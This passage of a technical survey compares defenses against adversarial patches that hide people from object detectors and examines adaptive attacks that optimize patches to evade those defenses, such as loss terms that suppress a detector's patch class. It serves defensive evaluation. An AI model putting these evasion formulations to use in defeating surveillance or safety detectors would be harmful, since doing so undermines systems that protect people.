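Here $S_\theta$ is the segmenter, $A$ pastes the patch $\delta$ into image $x$ at location $l$, $M$ is the true mask, and $L_{BCE}$ sums the error over all pixels. The segmenter then trains on a mix of these patched images and clean ones.

This training step needs no human labelling, because the program knows where it put the patch. It also doesn't involve the object detector, so it runs faster and the same segmenter can protect different detectors. Liu and colleagues reused theirs with SSD without retraining it. Because these patches are not optimized to fool a detector, the segmenter learns to find anything "patch-like", much as APRICOT's noise-trained detector did.

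The second component, shape completion, handles a mask with holes in it. Suppose the defender knows that patches are square. For every possible square $Q$ with sides of $s$ pixels, the program counts the pixels on which the segmenter's mask $\hat{M}$ and the square disagree, and divides by the square's area:

$$d(\hat{M}, Q) = \frac{\text{number of pixels where } \hat{M} \text{ and } Q \text{ differ}}{s^2}$$

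The completed mask covers every square for which $d$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$. If the segmenter's mask is within $\gamma$ of the true patch, the true patch is one of those squares, so the completed mask covers it. For example, suppose the segmenter misses 500 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch and wrongly marks 300 pixels outside it. The distance $d$ is 800 / 10,000 = 0.08, so any threshold of 0.08 or more guarantees full coverage, but the system also erases a margin around the patch.

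The guarantee depends on the segmenter being nearly right, which nobody has proved for any attack. It is also weaker when the patch size is unknown. On COCO, SAC tries squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. It raises the distance threshold $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.37, then 0.56 and so on, and stops as soon as any square qualifies. If the segmenter marks only a 25-pixel square in one corner of a 100-pixel patch, the smallest candidate matches it exactly, so the search stops at the first threshold and leaves most of the patch uncovered. The true square is at a distance of 0.94, so it would qualify only at a much higher threshold.

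Shape completion also assumes one patch per image, which is how Liu and colleagues tested it. If the segmenter perfectly marks two well-separated patches of equal size, the distance between its mask and either square is 1, because the other patch counts entirely as disagreement. The thresholds stop just short of 1, so by the published formula the step returns nothing. For patches of unknown shape, SAC combines the completed mask with the segmenter's own, which would still cover both patches.

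In the main tests, Liu and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each image and placed it at a random location. With 100-pixel patches on COCO, SAC raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 14.4% to 45.0%, close to the 49.0% the detector reached on clean images with or without SAC. On xView, a set of overhead images, SAC raised mAP from 5.3% to 23.2%, compared with 27.2% on clean images. A randomly placed patch often covers no object, so erasing it removes less useful information than erasing a patch from someone's chest.

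Liu and colleagues also measured each component's contribution, using patches optimized against the whole system. On COCO, self-adversarial training of the segmenter raised mAP from 18.7% to 40.5%, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0%. On xView, self-adversarial training raised mAP from 11.1% to 15.4%, and shape completion added more, raising it to 22.1%.

The physical test was small. Liu and colleagues labelled every patch in APRICOT pixel by pixel, trained a segmenter on most of the photographs, and tested it on the 138 photographs of the development set. The share of photographs in which the patch made the detector report the intended object fell from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (three).

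### PatchZero and the limit of erasure

PatchZero also marks patches pixel by pixel, but it makes no assumption about their shape. It enlarges the predicted mask by a few pixels to catch parts of the border that the network missed, then fills the masked area with the average color of the dataset.

In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues trained the segmentation network in two stages. They first used patches optimized against the downstream detector alone. Once the network had begun to find these, they switched to patches optimized against the network and the detector together, and generated new patches at every training step. They separated the stages because an untrained segmentation network gives nearly random gradients, and an attack that followed them would produce poor training patches.

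The comparison with a perfect mask shows how much erasing a patch could achieve. The experiment used Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, with randomly placed 120 × 120 pixel patches optimized against the detector alone.

| Images and defense | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| clean, no defense | 76.4% |
| clean, PatchZero | 75.3% |
| patched, no defense | 10.9% |
| patched, JPEG compression | 48.1% |
| patched, PatchZero | 66.1% |
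| patched, perfect mask | 68.8% |

A perfect mask still leaves AP 7.6 points below its clean value, presumably because the patch covers parts of objects that no mask can restore. PatchZero comes within 3 points of that limit. But the attack was fairly weak, because it could change each pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range, whereas a printed patch can have any color. Even JPEG compression, which mostly discards fine detail, recovered 37 points.

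Xu and colleagues describe three common failures. The network can miss a patch that resembles its background, the mask can leave some adversarial pixels exposed, and the patch can cover too much of the main object for the detector to recognize it. In tests on satellite photographs, they found that leaving even 1% of the patch uncovered, mostly at the border, could affect accuracy.

The fill color seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues compared black, gray and inpainted regions (inpainting reconstructs what might have been there). Black worked better than gray, and the results of inpainting varied with the defense, but they judged the overall effect small. Liu and colleagues instead suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with randomly placed black blocks. They did not test this, but it would help the detector get used to people who have a rectangle missing.

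### Erasing pixels by their influence

The defenses so far choose what to erase by its appearance. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, choose it by its effect on the detector. Their filter uses Grad-CAM, a method for measuring how much each part of an image contributes to a given output. For "person", Grad-CAM computes

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

where $F^k$ is the $k$-th feature map in the output layer, $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the "person" probability with respect to that map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The program then enlarges $L$ to the size of the image, which gives every pixel a score.

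Liang and colleagues found that the highest "person" scores in an image were mostly on the patch, even though the patch hides the person. The attack by Thys and colleagues lowers objectness and doesn't optimize the "person" probability. For 50.3% of patch pixels, the gradients of objectness and of the Grad-CAM score pointed in opposite directions, compared with 7.93% of ordinary pixels. So changing a patch pixel to lower objectness often raised its "person" score. Liang and colleagues speculate that the patch suggests phantom people in front of the real one and confuses the detector, but they don't claim to have a theory.

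Their filter paints the 15% of pixels with the highest scores gray and runs YOLO on the result. Without the filter, YOLO missed the person in all 50 patched images. With it, YOLO found the person in 46 of those images and still found the person in all 50 clean images. The filter takes about 85 milliseconds per image.

The filter erases 15% of every image, whether or not it contains a patch. This worked in the tests, but in a wide street scene, the pixels with the highest "person" scores could easily include most of the pedestrians. The proportion also needs tuning. In Liang and colleagues' example image, the detector missed the person when the filter erased less than 10% or more than 30%. This test also used only patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues. An attacker who knows about the signature can remove it from the patch, as Liang and colleagues showed themselves.

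Such a filter could still complement a patch class, because it doesn't need to have seen similar patches in training. If Ad-YOLO fails to recognize a dog-like patch, the filter might still detect it by its influence. This combination is untested in the work described here.

### Raising an alarm

An alarm requires a low rate of false alarms and a person or system that can act on it. A guard can look at the camera feed, while a self-driving car has to respond immediately, for example by slowing down. Raising an alarm doesn't require a precise mask of the patch or a way to recover the detection of the person it hides.

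A detector with a patch class can raise an alarm only when it recognizes a patch. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when the objectness map from its second network shows an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box, so it doesn't need to look for patches.

| Ordinary detector | Objectness map | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| draws a box | high | outputs the box |
| draws a box | low | outputs the box |
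| draws no box | high | raises an alarm |
| draws no box | low | reports nothing |

The second row preserves accuracy on clean images. The objectness map comes from a robust image classifier, and at the time even the best of these was more than 20 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary classifiers, so the map misses many real objects. Xiang and Mittal tuned it so that most of its errors are misses, which cause no alarms as long as the ordinary detector has drawn a box. As a result, DetectorGuard loses less than 1% of clean performance.

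For an object that DetectorGuard certifies, the fourth row can't occur under an attack that the certificate covers. Certification means that the system detects the object correctly in the clean image and that, for any patch pattern in any allowed position, it either draws a box on at least part of the object or raises an alarm.

The certificate covers only hiding attacks that use a single patch of limited size. Xiang and Mittal treat patches on the object, close to it and far from it as separate threat models. The box may cover only part of the object, since the patch may leave little of it recognizable, and the class may be wrong. They argue that a car that mistakes an approaching vehicle for a pedestrian will still stop. The alarm doesn't locate the patch or return the missing box. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system might set off alarms on purpose, and the guarantee doesn't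 protect against that.

Liang and colleagues propose a different alarm that recovers the person. It relies on the observation that if a detector finds a person in part of an ordinary image, it should also find that person in a larger part that includes it. A hiding patch breaks this rule, because the detector may find the person from the head or legs but lose them once the patch is in view.

1. Divide the image into 19 × 19 blocks and start with the block that has the highest "person" probability.
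2. While the detector finds no person in the region, extend the region toward the blocks most likely to contain one.
3. Once the detector finds a person, extend the region toward the blocks with the highest entropy, where a patch is most likely to be.
4. If the person disappears as the region grows, raise an alarm and output the person from the previous region.

This method flagged 95 of 100 patched images and none of 100 clean ones. In 50 of the patched images, Liang and colleagues had altered the patches to remove the Grad-CAM signature. Without any adjustment, the method also flagged all 20 images they tried from an attack that prints patterns on T-shirts. It takes about 1.5 seconds per image, so they suggest checking a sample of frames.

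Zero false alarms in 100 images is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For a camera checked every ten seconds, that would be about 260 false alarms a day. Before deployment, the system would need to be tested on thousands of ordinary frames, especially crowded ones, where a person can disappear from the detector's output for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### Which defense protects people best?

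Xu and colleagues could not compare PatchZero directly with SAC, because the two used different datasets and attacks and the SAC code was not yet public. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is broader but leaves out PatchZero. It tests all the defenses as forms of erasure, turning Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into masks. Without a defense, person AP averaged 30.74% over the 11 detectors. The table gives the averages for five of the defenses and each one's lowest score for any combination of detector and attack.

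| Defense | Mean person AP | Lowest person AP |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% |

PAD uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to look for regions that differ from their surroundings. It takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. It also performed worse than many of the other defenses on photographs of printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

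NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct only clean images well, so it reconstructs patches badly, and NutNet masks them. Unlike Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, which learn what patches look like, NutNet learns what ordinary images look like.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that NutNet gives the best protection. Its mean person AP is only 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard's, and it scored higher on six detectors and lower on five. Its advantage in the worst case is larger, at almost 9 points. Under attack, however, YOLOv7's person AP was 63.66% with NutNet and 65.14% with no defense, probably because NutNet also masks some of the background. Even on images without a patch, NutNet lowers YOLOv7's person AP from 95.58% to 87.20%.

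The benchmark does not show whether Ad-YOLO would do better if it used its own person boxes. Scoring both responses on the same patched images would show which one works better for a joint detector.

### Finding the patch and protecting the person

NAPGuard located patches far better than any other defense in the benchmark, while NutNet was only average. The next table compares the two on individual attacks. "Overlap" is the IoU between the defense's masks and the true patches.

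| Attack | NAPGuard: overlap | NAPGuard: person AP | NutNet: overlap | NutNet: person AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 65.18% | 74.36% | 20.80% | 72.32% |
| T-SEA | 77.18% | 79.21% | 18.05% | 68.03% |
| TC-EGA | 49.23% | 68.20% | 43.79% | 80.16% |
| GNAP | 10.59% | 81.26% | 38.86% | 80.50% |
| DM-NAP | 35.01% | 74.01% | 13.04% | 81.32% |

The defense with the higher overlap also had the higher person AP against only two of the five attacks, AdvPatch and T-SEA. Against DM-NAP, NutNet's masks barely overlapped the patches, yet its person AP was 7 points higher than NAPGuard's.

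Part of the explanation is that IoU penalizes masking too much and masking too little alike, although the two errors have very different effects. Suppose a patch is 50 × 50 pixels, or 2,500 in all. A mask that covers the whole patch and 10,000 pixels around it has an IoU of 20% but leaves no adversarial pixels. A mask that covers 80% of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 80% but leaves 500 adversarial pixels. Patch AP at an IoU of 0.5 would count the large mask's box as an error and the small one's as a success. For erasure, the large mask is often better, as long as it hides mostly background. NutNet tends to produce masks that are too large.

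Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging defenses by the AP of the attacked object, which they found to be highly consistent with a defense's effectiveness. Some of that agreement is built in, because they measured effectiveness by the attack's success rate, which also depends on whether the detector finds the person. Their recommendation is still right for erasure and for keeping the person's box, since both are meant to find the person. An alarm is meant to find the patch, so patch AP is a suitable measure, but as with APRICOT, it needs to be reported with the rate of false alarms on clean images.

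### More than one patch

A detector with a patch class can in principle handle several patches at once, because the number of patch boxes has no built-in limit. Zheng and colleagues tested this with one, two and three T-SEA patches.

| Defense | Detector | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | YOLOv3 | 32.20% | 29.83% | 27.14% |
| Ad-YOLO | YOLOv3 | 71.08% | 67.42% | 63.84% |
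| NAPGuard | YOLOv3 | 87.37% | 85.23% | 83.10% |
| none | Faster R-CNN | 43.67% | 41.04% | 36.52% |
| Ad-YOLO | Faster R-CNN | 73.07% | 69.34% | 65.70% |
| NAPGuard | Faster R-CNN | 85.92% | 84.14% | 81.35% |

Person AP with Ad-YOLO fell by about 7 points when the number of patches rose from one to three. The two undefended detectors lost 5 and 7 points, so most of the decline came from the extra patches doing more damage. Ad-YOLO's gain over no defense stayed between 37 and 39 points on YOLOv3 and between 28 and 30 on Faster R-CNN.

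Zheng and colleagues report that DetectorGuard on YOLOv3 scored 68.50% person AP with one patch and 68.32% with two, and they give no result for three. These figures are hard to interpret because DetectorGuard raises alarms rather than adding boxes, and they do not explain how an alarm counts toward AP.

### Patches that look like people to a detector

An appearing attack poses a different problem for a patch class, because the patch itself is meant to be detected as a person. Zheng and colleagues made such a patch against YOLOv2, using the method of Zhao and colleagues. They pasted it at random places in photographs without people and ran six detectors on the results. A higher person AP is worse in this test, since every "person" detected is false. Calculating AP requires a set of objects to be found, so the patches presumably served as the "people".

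| Defense | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | SSD | Mask R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.43% | 23.36% | 12.93% | 2.99% | 1.78% | 10.59% | 14.5% |
| Ad-YOLO | 35.13% | 25.84% | 14.48% | 4.65% | 2.76% | 13.25% | 16.0% |
| SAC | 18.23% | 24.07% | 10.96% | 7.01% | 1.79% | 6.20% | 11.4% |
| Jedi | 19.26% | 11.31% | 2.93% | 3.23% | 1.41% | 6.03% | 7.4% |
| Zmask | 6.50% | 9.66% | 5.23% | 12.01% | 2.16% | 2.42% | 6.3% |
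| DIFFender | 6.72% | 11.29% | 0.81% | 12.58% | 0.33% | 0.86% | 5.4% |
| NAPGuard | 1.04% | 0.90% | 0.23% | 0.70% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| NutNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find and repaint patches. Ad-YOLO was the only defense with a higher average false "person" AP than no defense. It raised this AP on five of the six detectors, by 1 to 3 points. Zheng and colleagues write that only Ad-YOLO made matters worse, but in their figures, other defenses also did so on individual detectors. SAC raised false "person" AP on three, Zmask on two, and Jedi and DIFFender on one each. The largest increase in the table, almost 10 points, came from DIFFender on SSD.

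Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Ad-YOLO can recognize pedestrians, so it classifies the patch as a "person". This is plausible because they optimized the patch to raise the "person" score in YOLOv2, which Ad-YOLO is based on, and "person" and "patch" compete for the same box. NAPGuard has no "person" class, and it removed nearly all the false detections.

But this explains only why Ad-YOLO failed to help. If Ad-YOLO labels the patch "person", it draws no patch box, the mask is empty, and the attacked detector receives the original image, so its AP should stay the same. For AP to rise, Ad-YOLO must have masked something in some images. A black rectangle in the wrong place might look like part of a person, or it might remove other false detections that had lowered the AP. Zheng and colleagues don't investigate this.

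The problem would probably be worse for a system that keeps Ad-YOLO's own person boxes, since a misclassified patch would be counted as a person. Even if Ad-YOLO reported both a person and a patch in the same place, the system could not tell from the boxes whether someone was standing behind the patch. Erasing the patch and running the detector again would usually settle this, because a real person's head and legs would still be visible. DetectorGuard would not help, because it treats a box without matching objectness as a harmless mismatch and outputs the box.

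Ad-YOLO was trained only on hiding patches worn by people. A simple improvement would be to add training images of appearing patches on empty backgrounds, labeled "patch" but not "person", so that training penalizes the network for the mistake that Zheng and colleagues describe.

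## Can an attacker defeat the patch class by optimizing against it?

In nearly all the tests described so far, the attacker ignored the patch class. An attacker who knows about it faces a harder problem if the system erases detected patches or raises an alarm, because the pattern must then keep both the "person" score and the "patch" score below the reporting threshold. If the system just keeps the detector's person boxes, only the person score matters.

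### Two scores to lower

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, wrote down this problem for image classifiers. They protected a classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability that an input is adversarial. Then they considered an attacker who knows both networks and changes the image $x$ to maximize

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{cls}(x, y) + \sigma\,J_{det}(x, 1)$$

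$J_{cls}$ is the classifier's error on the true label $y$. $J_{det}(x, 1)$ is the second network's error when the correct answer is "adversarial", so it is large when that network classifies the image as ordinary. The weight $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two errors. At 0 the attacker ignores the second network, and at 1 the attacker tries only to evade it.

For patches, the same idea adds a weighted term to the usual hiding loss:

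$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D},\, t\sim T}\big[\, J(A(\delta, x, t), y) + \lambda\, S(A(\delta, x, t))\,\big]$$

$J$ is the hiding loss and $A$ pastes the patch into the image, as before. $S$ is the defense's output, for example its highest patch score anywhere in the image, and $\lambda$ sets how much $S$ counts. Zheng and colleagues attacked Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard by adding each defense's output to the loss. Both defenses are ordinary networks, so an attacker with their weights can compute gradients through them.

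### One objectness score behind both classes

An attacker may not need the second term against a joint detector such as Ad-YOLO. Objectness multiplies every class score, so if objectness falls below the threshold, the detector drops the box whether its predicted class is "person" or "patch".

The person and the patch usually have separate boxes, each with its own objectness score. The following numbers are made up and assume a threshold of 0.25.

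| Box | Objectness | Class probability | Score | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| around the person | 0.80 | "person", 0.90 | 0.72 | yes |
| around the patch | 0.70 | "patch", 0.90 | 0.63 | yes |
| around the person, objectness lowered | 0.20 | "person", 0.90 | 0.18 | no |
| around the patch, objectness lowered | 0.20 | "patch", 0.90 | 0.18 | no |

In the last two rows, the detector reports nothing even though the class probabilities are as high as before. An attack on the "person" probability would hide only the person. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.30 in the first row reduces the person's score to 0.24, which hides the person, but the patch's box keeps its score of 0.63. Thys and colleagues found that the most effective loss was the highest objectness in the image, which is low only if both boxes have low objectness.

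This argument is based on the network's structure, and neither Ji and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested it. It doesn't show that a pattern with this effect exists. The person's box and the patch's box usually belong to the same grid cell, where YOLOv2 computes each box's objectness from the same 1,024 features but with different weights. Training can therefore set these weights so that the same features lower the person's objectness and raise the patch's.

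The defense holds only if, for every pattern the attacker could print, the patch's box stays above the threshold whenever the person's box drops below it. Training on a fixed set of patches teaches the detector to do this only for patterns that resemble them. Metzen and colleagues instead generated new adversarial images for every training batch and drew $\sigma$ at random, so that their second network was trained against attackers who divided their effort in many different ways. They report that this hardened the network against such attackers. Ad-YOLO's training included no patches made against its own patch class.

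### What Ad-YOLO's white-box test measured

Ji and colleagues attacked the trained Ad-YOLO using Thys and colleagues' method unchanged, and its person AP stayed at about 80%. The attack's loss had no separate term for the patch class, and Ji and colleagues did not report patch AP under this attack.

If the objectness argument is right, the missing term matters less than it seems to, because the patch's box can have the highest objectness in the image. But the attack may then have been bad at hiding people, because the loss depends only on the box with the highest objectness at each step. Suppose the patch's box has an objectness of 0.95 and the person's box 0.80. Lowering the person's objectness doesn't reduce the loss until the patch's has fallen to the same level. If the optimization never gets that far, person AP stays high even though the attack barely optimized against person detection.

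Patch AP would have helped distinguish the possibilities. A low patch AP beside a person AP of 80% would suggest that the attack had mainly suppressed the patch's box. If both were high, Ad-YOLO would have withstood an attack on both boxes, a stronger result than Ji and colleagues claim.

Even the two AP figures together would not show how many people escaped detection. Suppose 100 people wear the patch and the detector reports 80 of the people and 80 of the patches. If the 20 missed patches are on the 20 missed people, 20 people get past the system, but if they are all on people it detected, nobody does. A pattern that suppresses objectness in general would tend to produce the first outcome, so the useful measurement is the share of wearers for whom the detector reports neither the person nor the patch.

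Ji and colleagues also seem to have optimized only one patch against Ad-YOLO. They show a single patch and mention no repeats, although making a new one took only one day on one GPU.

The test shows that rerunning a well-known attack on Ad-YOLO's own weights doesn't hide most people, which is useful protection against someone who obtains the weights and uses an existing program. But it doesn't show how Ad-YOLO would do against an attacker who designs a loss for it, and it provides no evidence on whether the patch class can be evaded.

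### Classifiers with a class for attacks

Researchers had already tried adding a class for attacks to image classifiers, where attacks are usually faint changes to the whole image. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues gave classifiers one extra output and trained them to assign adversarial inputs to it. They reasoned that adversarial inputs must be distributed differently from the training data, since otherwise the model would classify them correctly, and that a model should be able to learn this difference.

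In tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, the model assigned more than 80% of adversarial inputs to the new class on two of the three datasets. On the third, it often failed to detect them, but the attacker had to change the input 150% more.

The weakness in the reasoning is that the attacker can use any input that fools the model, even if the inputs one attack algorithm produces are easy to recognize. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that optimization-based attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks require more computation.

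*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers and bypassed all of them. It considered three attackers: one who is unaware of the defense, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained weights. The table gives the results for three defenses that rely on a trained network. The size of a change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

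| Defense | Images | Detected when the attacker is unaware | Average change needed, undefended | Average change needed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| separate network (Gong and colleagues) | digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| network reading inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | small photographs | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |

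When the attacker had full knowledge of the defense, attacks on the first two defenses succeeded every time, and Carlini and Wagner describe the third as completely defeated. The altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner did not need a new method to attack the extra class. An attacker who wants the classifier to read a 3 as an 8 already has to make "8" score higher than every other class, so adding an "adversarial" class only adds one more score to exceed.

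For the separate networks, they combined the classifier and the second network into a single function with one extra class, which scores highest whenever the second network flags the input. An attacker with full access therefore faces much the same problem with an extra class as with a separate network, so choosing between a joint detector like Ad-YOLO and a separate one like NAPGuard doesn't by itself protect against this attacker.

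Keeping the weights secret didn't help either. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Grosse and colleagues' defense on different halves of the data and attacked one copy. The resulting images fooled the other copy 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defense, and the changes to the images were only 4% larger.

They also warn that attacking with the obvious loss often makes a defense look much stronger than it is. One defense randomly switches off parts of the network and flags inputs on which the answers vary. It still detected 60% of the adversarial images from their first adaptive attack, and they traced this failure to the form of their loss. A failed attack like the one on Ad-YOLO can therefore result from a poor choice of loss as easily as from a strong defense.

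Carlini and Wagner say they trained their copy of Metzen and colleagues' network on adversarial images made in advance. The version meant to resist adaptive attackers is trained on new adversarial images in every batch, so their attack doesn't settle how well that version resists such attackers.

The classifier results also transfer only partly to patches. Carlini and Wagner made a separate change for each image, while a worn patch has to work in every frame and survive printing, which makes the attacker's job harder. But the defended classifiers only forced the attacker to make a slightly larger change, and the size of the change doesn't limit a patch attacker, who can give any pixel inside the patch any printable color. These results are a good reason to distrust a detection rate measured against attackers unaware of the defense, but they don't prove that a patch class must fail.

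### Is it easier to detect a patch than to see past it?

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt claims about detecting attacks. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier that may refuse to answer. He calls it robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original image correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every altered image within $\epsilon$ of it. From any such detector, he shows how to build an ordinary classifier, one that must always answer, that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

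1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of this one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original image, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one. Any image the search finds is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image, so by the triangle inequality it is at most $\epsilon$ from the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the image found has the correct label.

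The search would take far too long to run, so the new classifier is useless in practice, but the proof that it exists is useful for checking claims of robustness. If a detector is 90% robust at some distance, a classifier with 90% robustness at half that distance exists in principle. Tramèr argues that such a classifier would be surprising even if it were slow, since the evidence suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. He applied the check to 14 published detection defenses and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

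The theorem holds for any metric, meaning any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual patch attack, which changes one square of limited size anywhere in the image, doesn't meet this condition. If the attacker's patch is on the left and the search in step 2 changes a square on the right, the resulting image differs from the original in two distant squares. Robustness to one patch doesn't guarantee that a detector will handle that image correctly.

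The proof works if the distance between two images is instead defined as the smallest number of squares of a given size that cover all the pixels where they differ. If one square covers the first set of changes and another covers the second, two squares cover both, so the triangle inequality holds. With $\epsilon = 2$, the theorem then implies that if a detector robust to two patches exists, so does a slow classifier robust to one. With $\epsilon = 1$, it guarantees robustness only to half a patch, which is no robustness because the distance is always a whole number.

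For a single patch, Tramèr's result leaves open whether detecting the attack is much easier than recognizing the object despite it. For two or more patches, the barrier applies. If a defense always reported either the person or an attack, whatever two patches the attacker used, then a slower system could always find the person despite one patch. The theorem is about classifiers, not lists of boxes, so applying it here requires treating "is there a person here?" as the classification task and "patch" as the refusal to answer.

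The barrier applies in full again if the patch always occupies the same known pixels, like a sticker on a camera lens. The search can then try every possible content for those pixels. One of these restores the original image, and a detector robust to patches in that place correctly labels every image it accepts. Such a detector can therefore be turned into a classifier robust to the same patch, without the factor of two. A patch 50 pixels square has $256^{7500}$ possible contents, so this search is infeasible in practice too.

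### Adaptive attacks on patch detectors

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the defenses in their benchmark. They repeated the published adaptive attack for the five defenses that already had one, including SAC and NutNet, and designed their own attacks for the others.

They conclude that adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". Of the four defenses that detect or segment patches (SAC, PAD, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard), only PAD stayed largely unaffected. They report the losses only in a chart and in words, so it is clear that Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard did worse, but not exactly by how much.

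This is still the most direct evidence that an attacker can optimize against a patch class. But in this benchmark Ad-YOLO only produces masks for another detector. The attacker had to lower the person confidence in that detector and the patch score in Ad-YOLO, and could not lower both through a shared objectness score. A single detector that predicts both classes might be easier to attack because of that shared score, or harder because the network that finds the person has also been trained on patched images.

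PAD relies on the segmentation model Segment Anything (SAM), and Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through it. They instead attacked PAD by constraining the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and appearance, the properties PAD checks. PAD may have resisted this attack because it is a strong defense or because the attack had no gradients to follow. SAM is a neural network, so an attacker might be able to approximate the steps that block the gradient. Nobody in this benchmark tried that, and PAD has therefore passed an easier test so far than Ad-YOLO or NAPGuard.

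PAD may be hard to attack partly because it is slow. It takes about 30 seconds per image, so one pass over 1,000 images takes more than eight hours, and an attacker who optimizes a patch against PAD itself would need many passes.

DIFFender resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet did, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of its diffusion model. That resistance might not hold against a stronger attack. The randomized classifier defense that Carlini and Wagner examined survived their first attack but failed against a better one.

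### Two verdicts on SAC

Zheng and colleagues found that SAC is easy to bypass. Liu and colleagues had reported almost the opposite after attacking the whole system, including its segmenter and shape completion. The table gives mAP on COCO with a 100 × 100 pixel patch.

| Defense | Attack on the detector only | Attack on detector and defense |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| adversarial training of the detector | 18.6% | 18.6% |
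| JPEG compression | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| spatial smoothing | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| smoothing of sharp gradients (LGS) | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| SAC | 45.0% | 44.0% |

The middle rows show why adaptive tests matter. Three simple ways of cleaning up the image each raised mAP by more than 20 points when the attacker ignored them, but nearly all of that gain vanished when the attacker took them into account. SAC lost only one point when the attacker targeted the whole system, and it kept more than 40% mAP against two other attack methods that also targeted the whole system.

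To attack SAC, Liu and colleagues had to get around the step that turns probabilities into yes-or-no masks, because no useful gradient passes through it. They replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, tried several versions of the attack, and kept the most damaging one. That version ignored SAC's search for a suitable distance threshold, because approximating the search as well made the attack weaker.

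Zheng and colleagues say they repeated this attack, so the different conclusions probably come from the different settings. Liu and colleagues optimized a new pattern for each image and pasted it in once. Zheng and colleagues optimize one universal pattern for all images and paste a copy onto every person. Several copies violate SAC's assumption of a single patch.

The universal patches are also smoother, because their objective penalizes differences between neighboring pixels and Liu and colleagues' objective did not. SAC had trouble with such patches even when they weren't optimized against it. Against AdvPatch, SAC's masks overlapped the true patches by only 21%, and person AP was 52.37%, compared with 33.89% without a defense. So SAC may have failed in the benchmark partly because the patches were unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues' setting is more relevant to detecting people who wear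 printed patches.

Liu and colleagues' results show that training a defense on attacks against itself helps, since that training accounted for most of SAC's gain on COCO under adaptive attack.

### Does avoiding detection weaken the patch?

A defender can argue that evading the patch class weakens the attack. Every added requirement leaves the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, as the weakness of the naturalistic patches suggests.

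The benchmark supports this reply for some defenses. Zheng and colleagues found that suppressing the signs Zmask and Jedi rely on also weakens the attack, so adapting to either defense gains the attacker little. But LGS detects abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, and a smooth patch can still hide a person, so LGS is easier to bypass.

Zmask responds to something closely tied to how a patch disturbs the detector, but the APRICOT results suggest that a patch class responds mostly to appearance, which an attacker may be able to change without weakening the patch much. One example is the TC-EGA patch, which evaded both Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard without being optimized to evade either.

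An attacker can also make the patch fainter. When Liu and colleagues limited how far each pixel could change, SAC's performance fell as the patch became harder to see, but SAC still did much better than the undefended detector. This option is mainly available to attackers who can edit the image file, because a patch printed on a shirt replaces whatever was there instead of changing it slightly.

How much attack strength the attacker must give up also depends on what the system does when it detects a patch. If it simply keeps the joint detector's person boxes, the attacker has no reason to evade the patch class and can set $\lambda$ to zero. If it erases detected patches, the attacker must evade the patch class, because a detected patch loses its effect. If it raises an alarm, the attacker must choose between a strong patch that triggers the alarm and a weaker one that may not hide anyone.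 None of the adaptive tests described here measured this trade-off for a patch class.

### What a convincing test would include

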